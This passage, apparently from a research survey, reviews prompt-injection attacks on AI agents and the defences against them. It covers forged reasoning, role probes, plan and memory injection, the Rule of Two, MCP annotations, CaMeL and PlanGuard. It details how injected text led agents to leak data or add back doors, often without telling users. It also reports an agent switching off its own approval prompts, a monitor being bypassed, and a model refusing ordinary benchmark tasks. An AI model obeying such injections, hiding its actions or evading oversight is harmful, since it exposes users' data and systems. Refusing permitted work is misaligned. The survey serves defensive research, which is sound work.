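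They then had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the clipped sentences and stock phrases typical of the target's reasoning. The forgeries' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Smaller changes had smaller effects. Normalising only the sentence structure reduced success from 61% to 26%, and replacing only the phrase "The user" reduced it to 42%. These exact figures are uncertain, because the paper attributes them to gpt-oss-20b but elsewhere gives a starting rate of over 80% for that model. The full rewrite, however, made the attack much weaker on every model.

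The researchers ran the style test only on chat requests, where the attacker is the user. The results suggest why the web page attack worked, but the researchers didn't measure how often an agent would leak the file after reading a page with rewritten reasoning.

### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

To look for a cause inside the models, Ye and colleagues built what they call role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally for each token. The researchers took ordinary web text and placed identical passages in each of the roles they were studying. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only how the role markers changed the model's internal state. For a token *t* with internal state *h*, its "CoTness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role:

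CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning | *h*)

"Userness" is the same measure for the user role.

In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe scored the model's reasoning at 85% for CoTness with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as user text. In this example, the style determined the score and the markers made almost no difference. In four models, text written by users still scored 76% to 88% for Userness when the markers labelled it as a tool result.

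Forged reasoning in the chat attacks scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. The rewritten forgeries averaged 29%. When the researchers sorted the attempts by score, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

They also ran 1,000 attempts against the web page agent without any forged reasoning. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some labelled it as tool output, and some gave no label. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

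This last result concerns outside text that the model takes for a user's request rather than its own plan, but it extends the explanation to ordinary prompt injection. It comes only from gpt-oss-20b, the model that was easiest to fool with plain commands. Userness predicted success even after the researchers accounted for the role that each version claimed, so the score doesn't just reflect user labels.

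### What a readable signal does and doesn't explain

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, therefore changed the internal states of small open models to see the effect. Their probe separated commands the user wanted carried out from identical commands the user only wanted summarised. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it ranked a real instruction above a piece of data about 92% of the time, even when formatting cues were misleading.

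Altering this signal in the model's earlier layers never changed which tool it chose, but the same kind of change in later layers switched the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Role information can therefore affect tool choice, but it doesn't necessarily do so at every layer where it can be read.

The signal was also less useful against attacks in a more realistic test environment. Adjusting it left the attacks' success rate close to the original 34.6%, while adjusting a different signal, which the researchers derived by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones, lowered the rate to 21.2%. This suggests that role confusion is only part of what happens in a successful injection. The result weakens Ye and colleagues' broader claim that role confusion explains prompt injection, but it doesn't refute their work, because their probes measured something slightly different in mostly larger models.

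### Results on newer models

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested forged reasoning on models from 2026. They asked an agent to summarise a business document containing planted text. The text was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which the attacker could read secrets or add a back door to a code project.

To write the forgeries, the researchers asked each model openly to do the malicious tasks and copied the reasoning it produced. They tried each forgery with and without the special markers that show where reasoning begins and ends. The table gives success rates over 50 runs, first for the connection and then for the back door:

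| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, markers | MiniMax-M2.5, no markers | GLM-5.2, markers | GLM-5.2, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Ordinary request | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Forged reasoning still works on some recent models that ignored the same task when it was presented as a request. But the two models differed greatly, so an attacker would usually do best by knowing which one the agent uses. The style of the copied reasoning may not fully explain its success, because it also contained the model's own working plan for the attack. The ordinary request may also have been unusually easy to recognise as suspicious, because it described the task as a hidden security exercise.

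The markers mattered much more here than the tomato conversation suggests. Removing them from incoming text would have cut the attack's success rate on MiniMax-M2.5 to about a fifth of the original. Illendula and colleagues rightly call this defence unreliable because some attacks survive it, but it still seems worth doing. In a separate chat test, removing the markers helped greatly with GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

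Users would often not learn of the attempt. When the forgery had its markers, the agent's final answer never mentioned the planted text in 68% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and task. With the ordinary request, the answer left out the planted text in at most 18% of runs.

Neither study of forged reasoning tested a Claude or Gemini model. Claude Opus 5's strong browser results are encouraging, but The Decoder's report on them doesn't mention forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to recognise this particular attack, but worry that attackers will then find another style that works.

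*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that, in one family of models, the larger ones were better at resisting attacks in the user's message but no better, and sometimes worse, at resisting the same kind of attack inside their reasoning. This is a reason to test the two kinds of resistance separately.

### Whether more reasoning helps

In the available comparisons, reasoning before acting often doesn't make a model safer, even though it gives the model a chance to detect that something is wrong.

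*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared Qwen-Flash with its reasoning switched on and off, using two kinds of attack in four settings. Attacks succeeded more often with reasoning on in seven of the eight comparisons. In banking tasks, for example, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected tasks but no better at spotting them.

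*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) varied the amount of reasoning. A reasoning version of the small model Phi-4 resisted every injection when it could use 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% when it could use 8,000.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined when an agent decides to comply with an injection. The researchers compared the same situations with reasoning on and off, and estimated how much of the outcome was already settled when the model read the injection. With reasoning on, less was settled at that point and more depended on what the model wrote next. In most runs where the agent complied, it had discussed the injection early in its reasoning, so noticing the text wasn't enough to make the agent reject it.

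These studies used fairly small or inexpensive models, and their results may not apply to the strongest current ones. They also compare more reasoning with less, so they don't show what happens when a separate planner reviews each step.

### Plan injection: changing the stored list of steps

To use forged reasoning, an attacker must get the model to treat the text as its own. An attacker who can edit the agent's saved plan can skip this step. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested such edits on two open-source web agents.

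One of them, Browser-use, has no explicit planner. It picks one step at a time based on the user's goal and its record of past actions. The other, Agent-E, has a planner that writes a list of steps and passes them one at a time to a component that operates the browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the list and revises it if necessary. Both systems used GPT-4o to decide what to do.

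The researchers inserted text into Browser-use's memory or Agent-E's plan. They used three kinds of instruction, which they called non-contextual, task-aligned and context-chained:

- A non-contextual step has nothing to do with the task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search.
- A task-aligned step mentions the task, for example by recommending a certain shop for the ingredients.
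- A context-chained step leads gradually from the task to the theft. The agent might look for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker's site.

In 45 web tasks, the attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. With defensive instructions in place, the success rates were:

| Inserted step | Browser-use, no planner | Agent-E, with planner |
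|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 19% | 0% (in a separate set of privacy tasks) |
| Related to the task | 31% | 20.6% |
| Linked to the task by a chain of steps | 63% | 46% |

The planner rejected thefts that had no connection to the user's request but accepted many that seemed to follow from it. Patlan and colleagues attribute this to the planner checking steps against the user's goal. The check worked better against crude instructions than against thefts that looked like a useful extra service.

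The attack's success also depended on the task. When users asked for an opinion, such as which technology product had been the most influential, Agent-E gave the attacker's answer in 70.7% of runs with the crude version of the attack and 94.7% with the task-aligned version. For factual questions, the rates were 0% and 18.7%. A planner can check a false fact against its existing knowledge or the information it retrieves, but an opinion rarely conflicts with the user's request.

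### How far the planner deserves the credit

The attacker in this study could change the agent's stored memory but not web pages or the user's instructions. Someone who only publishes an ordinary web page can't normally change that memory. Patlan and colleagues argue that memory kept on a user's device or with an outside service may be easier to reach, for example through a malicious browser extension. An agent that saves notes from web pages could also add the attacker's text to its own memory.

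The planner offered little visible protection when the researchers attacked through web pages. Without added defences, both agents leaked data in more than 80% of attempts, through either web pages or stored context. Telling the agent to treat page text as data and warning it about misuse of its tools made page attacks on Agent-E much less successful. Attacks that edited the agent's plan just once still worked, presumably because those instructions led the agent to distrust web pages but not its own plan.

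Apart from the planner, the two agents also differ in what information they store, and the attacker changed the execution history in one and the plan in the other. The table is therefore good evidence that Agent-E filtered crude instructions better, but not that adding a planner to Browser-use would have the same effect.

### When the poisoned result arrives

A plan can also protect an agent if it finishes the task before reading the hostile text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which tool result contained the injection. The 20 scenarios covered ordinary jobs such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report, and each had an expected sequence of three tools. GPT-4o-mini gave these results over 20 runs per position:

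| Position of the poisoned result | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The overall rate is the chance that the agent reaches the text multiplied by the chance that it then follows it. For the first result, that is 0.90 × 0.67, or 60%. For the second, it is 0.35 × 0.57, or 20%. Most of the drop comes from the lower chance of reaching the text, because the agent often answered the user after one call and never saw the second result.

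The agent also seemed to resist more often when it encountered the injection later. Rashidi suggests this is because the agent has by then collected legitimate results and has a clearer idea of the task, but notes that longer tasks may differ in other ways. The difference could also be chance, since only seven runs reached the second position and only seven reached the third.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow an injection at any position. At the first position, however, in 9 of the 20 runs it made no tool call and so didn't read the attacker's text. It resisted the injection in the other 11. A model that avoids tools will do well on this test but may not be safer in a job that requires them.

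Rashidi recommends checking at least the first tool result, because injections there accounted for two thirds of the successful attacks. This is risky advice for an agent that browses the web. In the printer-paper example, the assistant reads the company's database before it fetches the supplier's page, so a filter on the first result would check the trusted data and miss the untrusted page. An attacker may also put the injection in text that the agent must read to finish its task. In tasks that involved reading files, injections in the second result succeeded in three of four scenarios.

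### When planning filters an injection and when it amplifies one

Evidence suggests planning helps when the agent compares each new step with the user's request. As in teams of agents, this check is weak against an instruction that looks like a sensible next step.

Planning can increase the risk when the agent keeps revising its plan in response to what it reads. A saved plan also keeps a successful injection in effect, because the agent consults the plan again after every step and may have no record of where an entry came from.

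This complicates one of Ye and colleagues' suggestions. They note that coding agents often abandon their plans halfway through a task, and propose putting plans in a separate role that models would learn to treat as binding. That could stop a web page from diverting the agent. But if an attacker could imitate or edit text in that role, the agent would stick to the attacker's steps more firmly than it does now.

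No study described here settles whether a planner makes a single agent safer when it reads web pages. *PEAR* tests only systems with a planner, so it can't show what would happen without one. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* compares the same situations with reasoning on and off, which is the right kind of comparison, but reasoning isn't the same as a planner that checks steps.

A direct test would run one model with the same tools, tasks and hostile pages in three arrangements: no planner, a plan fixed before the first fetch, and a plan that the agent revises after each result. Researchers would have to place the injected text at the same points in the task each time and record whether the agent reached it. Otherwise a planner that skipped a page or failed to finish the task would seem to resist attacks. Attackers would also need equal time to adapt to each arrangement, since a crude injection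 would make the planner look more secure than it is.

Such a test would need about 275 independent runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true success rates were 31% without a planner and 20.6% with one, as in the table for task-related steps.

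## Rules on which capabilities one agent may hold together

Developers can't yet rely on planning or training to keep an agent from following malicious instructions on a web page, but they can limit what the agent could do if it followed them. In October 2025, Meta published a rule for setting such limits that builds on the lethal trifecta.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns three properties of an agent:

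- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate with the outside. Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a record or a setting.

An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three at once, a person must approve the agent's actions or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

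The name comes from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates Chromium's "Rule of 2" to 2019. Under that rule, a piece of code may combine at most two of these three things: untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers damage. Its property B includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its property C includes changing state as well as sending data out. In the GitHub Copilot attack, for example, injected text got the agent to switch off its own approval prompts by editing a settings file. No private data had to leave the computer, so a check for the trifecta could have missed the attack. The agent did have all three Rule of Two properties, because it was processing injected text, the user's computer is a sensitive system,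 and editing a file changes state.

A developer can often remove a property without removing a tool. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that could forward a user's inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment without real data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

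### One assistant, minus one capability at a time

The assistant that compared printer-paper prices has all three properties. Its web fetch tool brings in untrusted text, its database connection gives it access to private data, and its file tool changes state. The table lists the drawbacks of each way of complying with the rule.

| Capability removed | How to remove it | What the assistant can still do | Work lost |
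|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | Turn off web fetching and exclude any records or files that outsiders can write | Report on the company's own orders and save the report | Any comparison with the supplier's current prices |
| B: private data and sensitive systems | Disconnect the database and confine file writing to an isolated folder | Collect suppliers' prices and save them in a table | The comparison with what the company pays, which the manager has to make by hand |
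| C: changing state and communicating | Turn off file writing, make the database read-only and fetch only addresses the manager has chosen | Compare the prices and answer in the chat | The saved report, and any search for other products or suppliers |

Removing C disrupts this task the least, because the manager can copy the answer into a file. But turning off the file tool isn't enough to remove C, because the assistant could still put private data in a web address or, as in the Supabase case, in a table that an outsider can read. In its travel assistant example, Meta deals with the web address problem by limiting web requests to addresses from trusted sources.

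The removal of B is easy to undo by accident. If the manager pastes the company's prices into the request, the agent's context contains private data again.

The rule also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session, as long as an attack can't use untrusted input to reach private data and then send it out. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and permanently loses outside communication. The office assistant could fetch the supplier's prices first and then query the database. It could still make the comparison, but it couldn't go back to the web after learning which products the company buys.

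Meta mentions only turning off communication when the assistant makes the switch. The assistant should lose its write access too, because the supplier's text is still in its context and could lead it to alter the company's records. A new session would clear the context, but that wouldn't help if the assistant then read a file into which it had earlier copied the supplier's text.

### Whether two properties are already too many

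Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harm that his trifecta leaves out. He soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to secrets. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

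Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but the rule then works only if developers recognise which systems are sensitive. Cline's developers might have thought that their issue-sorting assistant barely had B, because the build cache that led to the publishing credentials didn't look sensitive.

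In practice, an agent rarely has C without B, because a file or record worth changing usually matters to someone. A developer therefore often has to choose between letting the agent read untrusted text and letting it act on anything important.

Tim Kellogg's proposed rule consists of just this choice. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) explains that a tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and that an agent should avoid mixing the two. This rule forbids the pair that worried Willison without an exception. Someone still has to decide which actions are critical, though, and the answer can depend on the agent's other tools. For example, a database query triggered by an attacker does little harm if the agent cannot send out the result.

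### Whether useful agents need all three

Another objection is that the most useful agents need every property. An email assistant, for example, needs to read strangers' messages, consult old ones and send replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background jobs where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

For these agents, the rule falls back on human supervision, but people tire of approving actions. Meta itself gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes developers overwhelmed by prompts when an agent asks about everything. Anthropic's usage figures show that many experienced users let the agent run without approvals.

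The rule does allow the assistant to ask for approval less often. The office manager could let it read the web page and the database freely and approve only the final step, saving the report. A person can check a finished report fairly easily, but a long web address with data hidden in it is much harder to judge.

Meta also hopes to replace some human approvals with oversight agents and names its LlamaFirewall software as one starting point. People would then have fewer actions to approve, but Jha, Triedman and colleagues got control-flow hijacking attacks past LlamaFirewall's checks, so an oversight agent may not yet be the "reliable" check that the rule requires.

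Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how well the alternatives work. Willison discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), adapting each attack to the defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta recommends using alongside the Rule of Two, fixed attacks succeeded 26% of the time and automated adaptive ones 94%.

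Willison thinks these results strongly support the rule, which limits the damage even when nobody detects the attack. The case is weaker for today's best models, since attackers rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests. For low-stakes work, a developer could reasonably rely on such a model and let the agent keep all three properties. The rule is more clearly worth following where a single successful attack would have serious consequences, as one did for Cline's developers.

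Even then, Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or an injection that merely makes its answer misleading.

### Toxic flow analysis: looking for bad combinations in advance

To apply the Rule of Two, a user has to know what every connected tool can do. Toxic flow analysis automates part of this work. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would lead to a security violation. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at the security company Snyk, introduced the analysis in July 2025.

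The analysis works in three steps:

1. It maps the orders in which the agent could call its tools.
2. It labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out.
3. It searches the map for dangerous sequences and scores them.

Invariant Labs released an early version of this analysis in MCP-scan, a program that examines the servers installed in applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. MCP-scan looks at the whole set of servers a user has connected, so it can warn about combinations of tools from different makers. SCAN-MCP is a different program that searches the code of one server at a time. For the printer-paper assistant, the analysis in MCP-scan should find the route from the supplier's page to the database and out through a web address.

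A scan before the agent runs can only show what might happen. Invariant Labs acknowledges that security breaches typically arise while agents are running, when a seemingly harmless system receives a malicious instruction or sensitive data. The framework can also use data from running agents, but by then it is too late for an early warning.

Some of the earlier cases would also be hard to catch because the tools' descriptions wouldn't mention postmark-mcp's hidden recipient, customers' access to a support table or the build cache that Cline's assistant shared.

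False alarms may be as much of a problem as missed attacks. A scanner that looks for the trifecta will flag most general-purpose assistants, and users who see the same warning every time may stop reading it. Invariant Labs' announcement gives no figures on missed flows or false alarms. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but still rates it "Assess", the consultancy's label for techniques worth exploring.

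### What MCP declares about a risky tool

A scanner or client needs labels for each tool, and MCP has offered a standard way to supply some since March 2025. A server's maker can attach "annotations" to a tool, including four yes-or-no hints. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog set out their meanings in March 2026:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if the maker leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
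| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers come without annotations, and some clients don't apply the defaults strictly. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a warning before running a destructive one. Vaughan writes that Codex CLI uses the hints for its approval decisions.

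These hints aren't enough to apply the Rule of Two. Property A roughly matches the open-world hint, and the state-changing part of property C matches the read-only hint, but no hint indicates that a tool reads private data.

Hints can mislead even when a tool's maker sets them honestly. A web fetch tool doesn't change anything on the user's computer, so its maker can fairly call it read-only. A client may then run it without asking the user, even though the web address can carry data out. A support-ticket database might count as a closed world even though any customer can put text in it.

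A malicious server can also give false hints, such as describing a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every such flag a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

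Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed trust and sensitivity labels, which could help a client detect when a session has the whole trifecta. The proposal was a draft in March. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes in the July revision, doesn't mention the proposal or any change to the four hints.

### Who has to enforce the rest

The July 2026 revision of MCP mainly makes the protocol easier to run at scale and tightens its logins. Two of its changes also help control what agents do. Each web request now names the tool in its header, so a gateway (a checkpoint between agents and servers) can block a tool without reading the whole message, according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Servers can also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation without keeping a connection open.

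The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. MCP's sessions linked a client to a server, whereas a session in Meta's Rule of Two covers everything in one agent's context. But the change does affect who can apply the rule. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that gateways now have to inspect every call, because checking the start of a session is no longer enough. However, a gateway that judges each call separately can't detect that the agent read a stranger's page two calls earlier unless it has a record of which calls belong together.

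Servers are less able to enforce these rules, since each one can check only the calls it receives. The Model Context Protocol specification also forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. A server therefore can't implement Meta's one-way switch by withdrawing its writing tools once the agent has read private data. It may offer fewer tools to a client with narrower permissions, so the application that runs the agent could log in with narrower permissions. The application could also stop offering the writing tools to the model.

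Kale also warns about handles, which replace some uses of sessions. A handle is text, such as a shopping-basket number, that the server gives the model to pass back in later calls. Kale argues that an attacker who plants or reads a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. This is true for servers without logins, where anyone who has the handle can use it, but too strong for servers that follow the specification's advice to check the caller's permissions on every call. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026, though the figure doesn't show how many lacked a login.

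The specification mostly makes recommendations for the application itself. Servers must validate what they receive and control access, but clients only "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show what a tool is about to send. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, it gives such words formal force only when they are in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. It also states that MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

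That leaves most of the work to the host, the application that runs the model. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It assigns each known type of attack on MCP systems to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, then maps existing defences onto the same parts. Most defences protect individual tools, with persistent gaps at the host, in network connections and in the supply of servers. The assignments rest on the researchers' judgement about who controls what, not on tests of which defences work. But the host is the obvious place to enforce a rule about combinations, because it has access to both the agent's list of tools and what the agent has already read.

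The Model Context Protocol blog advises client developers to use hints from untrusted servers only as information for the user, and to base guarantees on controls that don't depend on anyone's description of a tool. If an agent must never send data out, for example, the developer should block its network access.

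## Tracking and confining data while the agent runs

The Rule of Two protects an agent by removing one of its capabilities. When a job needs all of the capabilities, developers can instead control what the agent does with data. They can commit the agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text, label the data and block tool calls that would misuse it, or limit the agent to a few files and websites.

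Suppose the printer-paper assistant also has an email tool. The office manager asks it to compare the supplier's price with what the company last paid and email the result to the company's accountant. The supplier's page contains hidden instructions to look up the company's latest order record and send it to an outside address.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text and has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. It would handle the manager's request like this:

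1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program queries the database for the last order, fetches the supplier's page, extracts the price, compares the two and emails the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables that the planning model doesn't see.
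3. When the program needs the price, the interpreter gives the page to the reading model, which returns the price in a fixed format, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values it computed from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

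The hidden instruction reaches only the reading model. That model has no email tool, so it cannot send email even if it follows the instruction. The program sends only one email, to the accountant.

The labels matter when the attacker can influence a value that the plan uses. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the order record to "the sales contact on the supplier's page", the plan would include an email to whatever address the page lists. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the reading model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block anything from being sent to it.

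An attacker can still alter content without changing the allowed plan. The supplier's page could cause the reading model to return a false price, and the accountant would receive a wrong comparison from a trusted colleague's assistant. A policy could block emails containing anything derived from a web page, but then the assistant couldn't do what the manager asked.

The tracking also has gaps. In CaMeL's interpreter, if untrusted text decides which branch of the program runs, a variable that depends on that choice can still carry a trusted label. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified this flaw, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

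### How many tasks CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack, with injections planted in the data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL brings the attack success rate on AgentDojo close to zero and still completes many tasks.

The number of tasks an agent completes with the CaMeL defence depends on the model. In a run by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. They didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so the defence may not have caused all the failures. In 22 tasks, for example, the security rules allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

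Peters-Gill and colleagues did make this comparison, on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They found that protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated everything in those instructions as trusted, and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. This is a form of control-flow hijacking, because the planted text changed the messaging agent's plan, though not the coordinating agent's.

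Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. Instructions go through one, and values that came from tools go through the other, where the receiving agent's planning model can't read them. The interpreter enforces the separation. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the attack success rate:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
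|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91%, 1.5% | 84%, 0% | 84%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87%, 0% | 73%, 0% | 66%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78%, 36% | 38%, 0.5% | 25%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76%, 25% | 42%, 0.4% | 27%, 0% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks, because it refused the other 52 even when there was no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

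The two newer models lost far fewer tasks than the older ones, probably because they write better programs, but they also needed the defence less. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by 13 to 21 percentage points and prevented no successful attacks. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to guard against cleverer attacks than the benchmark's. The researchers switched off all policies based on labels, so these figures include only the tasks lost by fixing the plan in advance, and policies would probably block some more.

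### Tasks that need a new plan halfway through

Most of the failures in that study happened because the agent had fixed its plan before seeing any data. For example, the supplier's page might show that the paper is now sold under another name. An ordinary assistant would look up the new product. CaMeL can do so only if the planning model wrote a branch for this case in advance.

AgentDojo understates this problem. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks out of its 97 that require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require this and take about seven steps on average. AgentDyn's web pages also contain helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

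*AutoDojo* (2026) points out that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model that Li and colleagues tested. No attack succeeded either, but that is little evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Some of the failures might therefore come from the set-up, though a fixed plan is clearly a poor fit for these tasks.

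A planning model can try to anticipate more situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planning model writes a program with about 40 branches for things that may or may not happen, such as a cookie banner appearing. A second model checks the screen and reports which case applies. The approach can work, but it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

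The more branches a plan has, the more options an attacker has for steering the agent. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes dismissing such banners. The click takes the agent to the attacker's website, even though the agent has followed its plan exactly.

Nikolaou and colleagues' successor system, CaMeLoT, tries to avoid wasted work by checking the program before it runs. It translates the program into a map of every path the agent could take, and standard verification software searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the manager wanted the record sent to the address on the supplier's page, CaMeLoT could reject the plan before the assistant queried the database. It can then describe the prohibited path to the planning model, which writes a new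 plan.

CaMeLoT completed 51 AgentDojo tasks, about as many as CaMeL. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. But it could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies examined, because the others depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can open a shared file at a given moment. It therefore supplements CaMeL's checks.

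### PlanGuard: comparing each call with an expected plan

A developer can also leave an existing agent as it is and check its calls against a plan that an attacker couldn't influence. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) use a separate planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the calls it expects, including their arguments. The agent then works normally, and PlanGuard examines each call before it runs:

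- If the call matches an expected one exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't in the plan at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 and told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide PlanGuard's effect. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Its last check reduced the share of legitimate actions it wrongly blocked from 27% to 1% in one half of the benchmark and from 38% to 3% in the other. Without that check, PlanGuard often blocked legitimate actions because of trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek".

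These results probably overstate how well PlanGuard works. Li and colleagues note that InjecAgent's tasks take a single step, so a planner can easily predict what a legitimate agent will do. PlanGuard may raise more false alarms on longer tasks.

The manager's request would also test PlanGuard's weaker part. The plan already includes an email, so an email that stole data would differ from the planned one only in its recipient and contents. PlanGuard would have to rely on its last check, in which a model reads the call's arguments and the agent's stated reasons. An attacker may be able to influence both. Gong and Deng argue that strict formats make it hard to hide a message in a date or an account number, but the body of an email has no such format.

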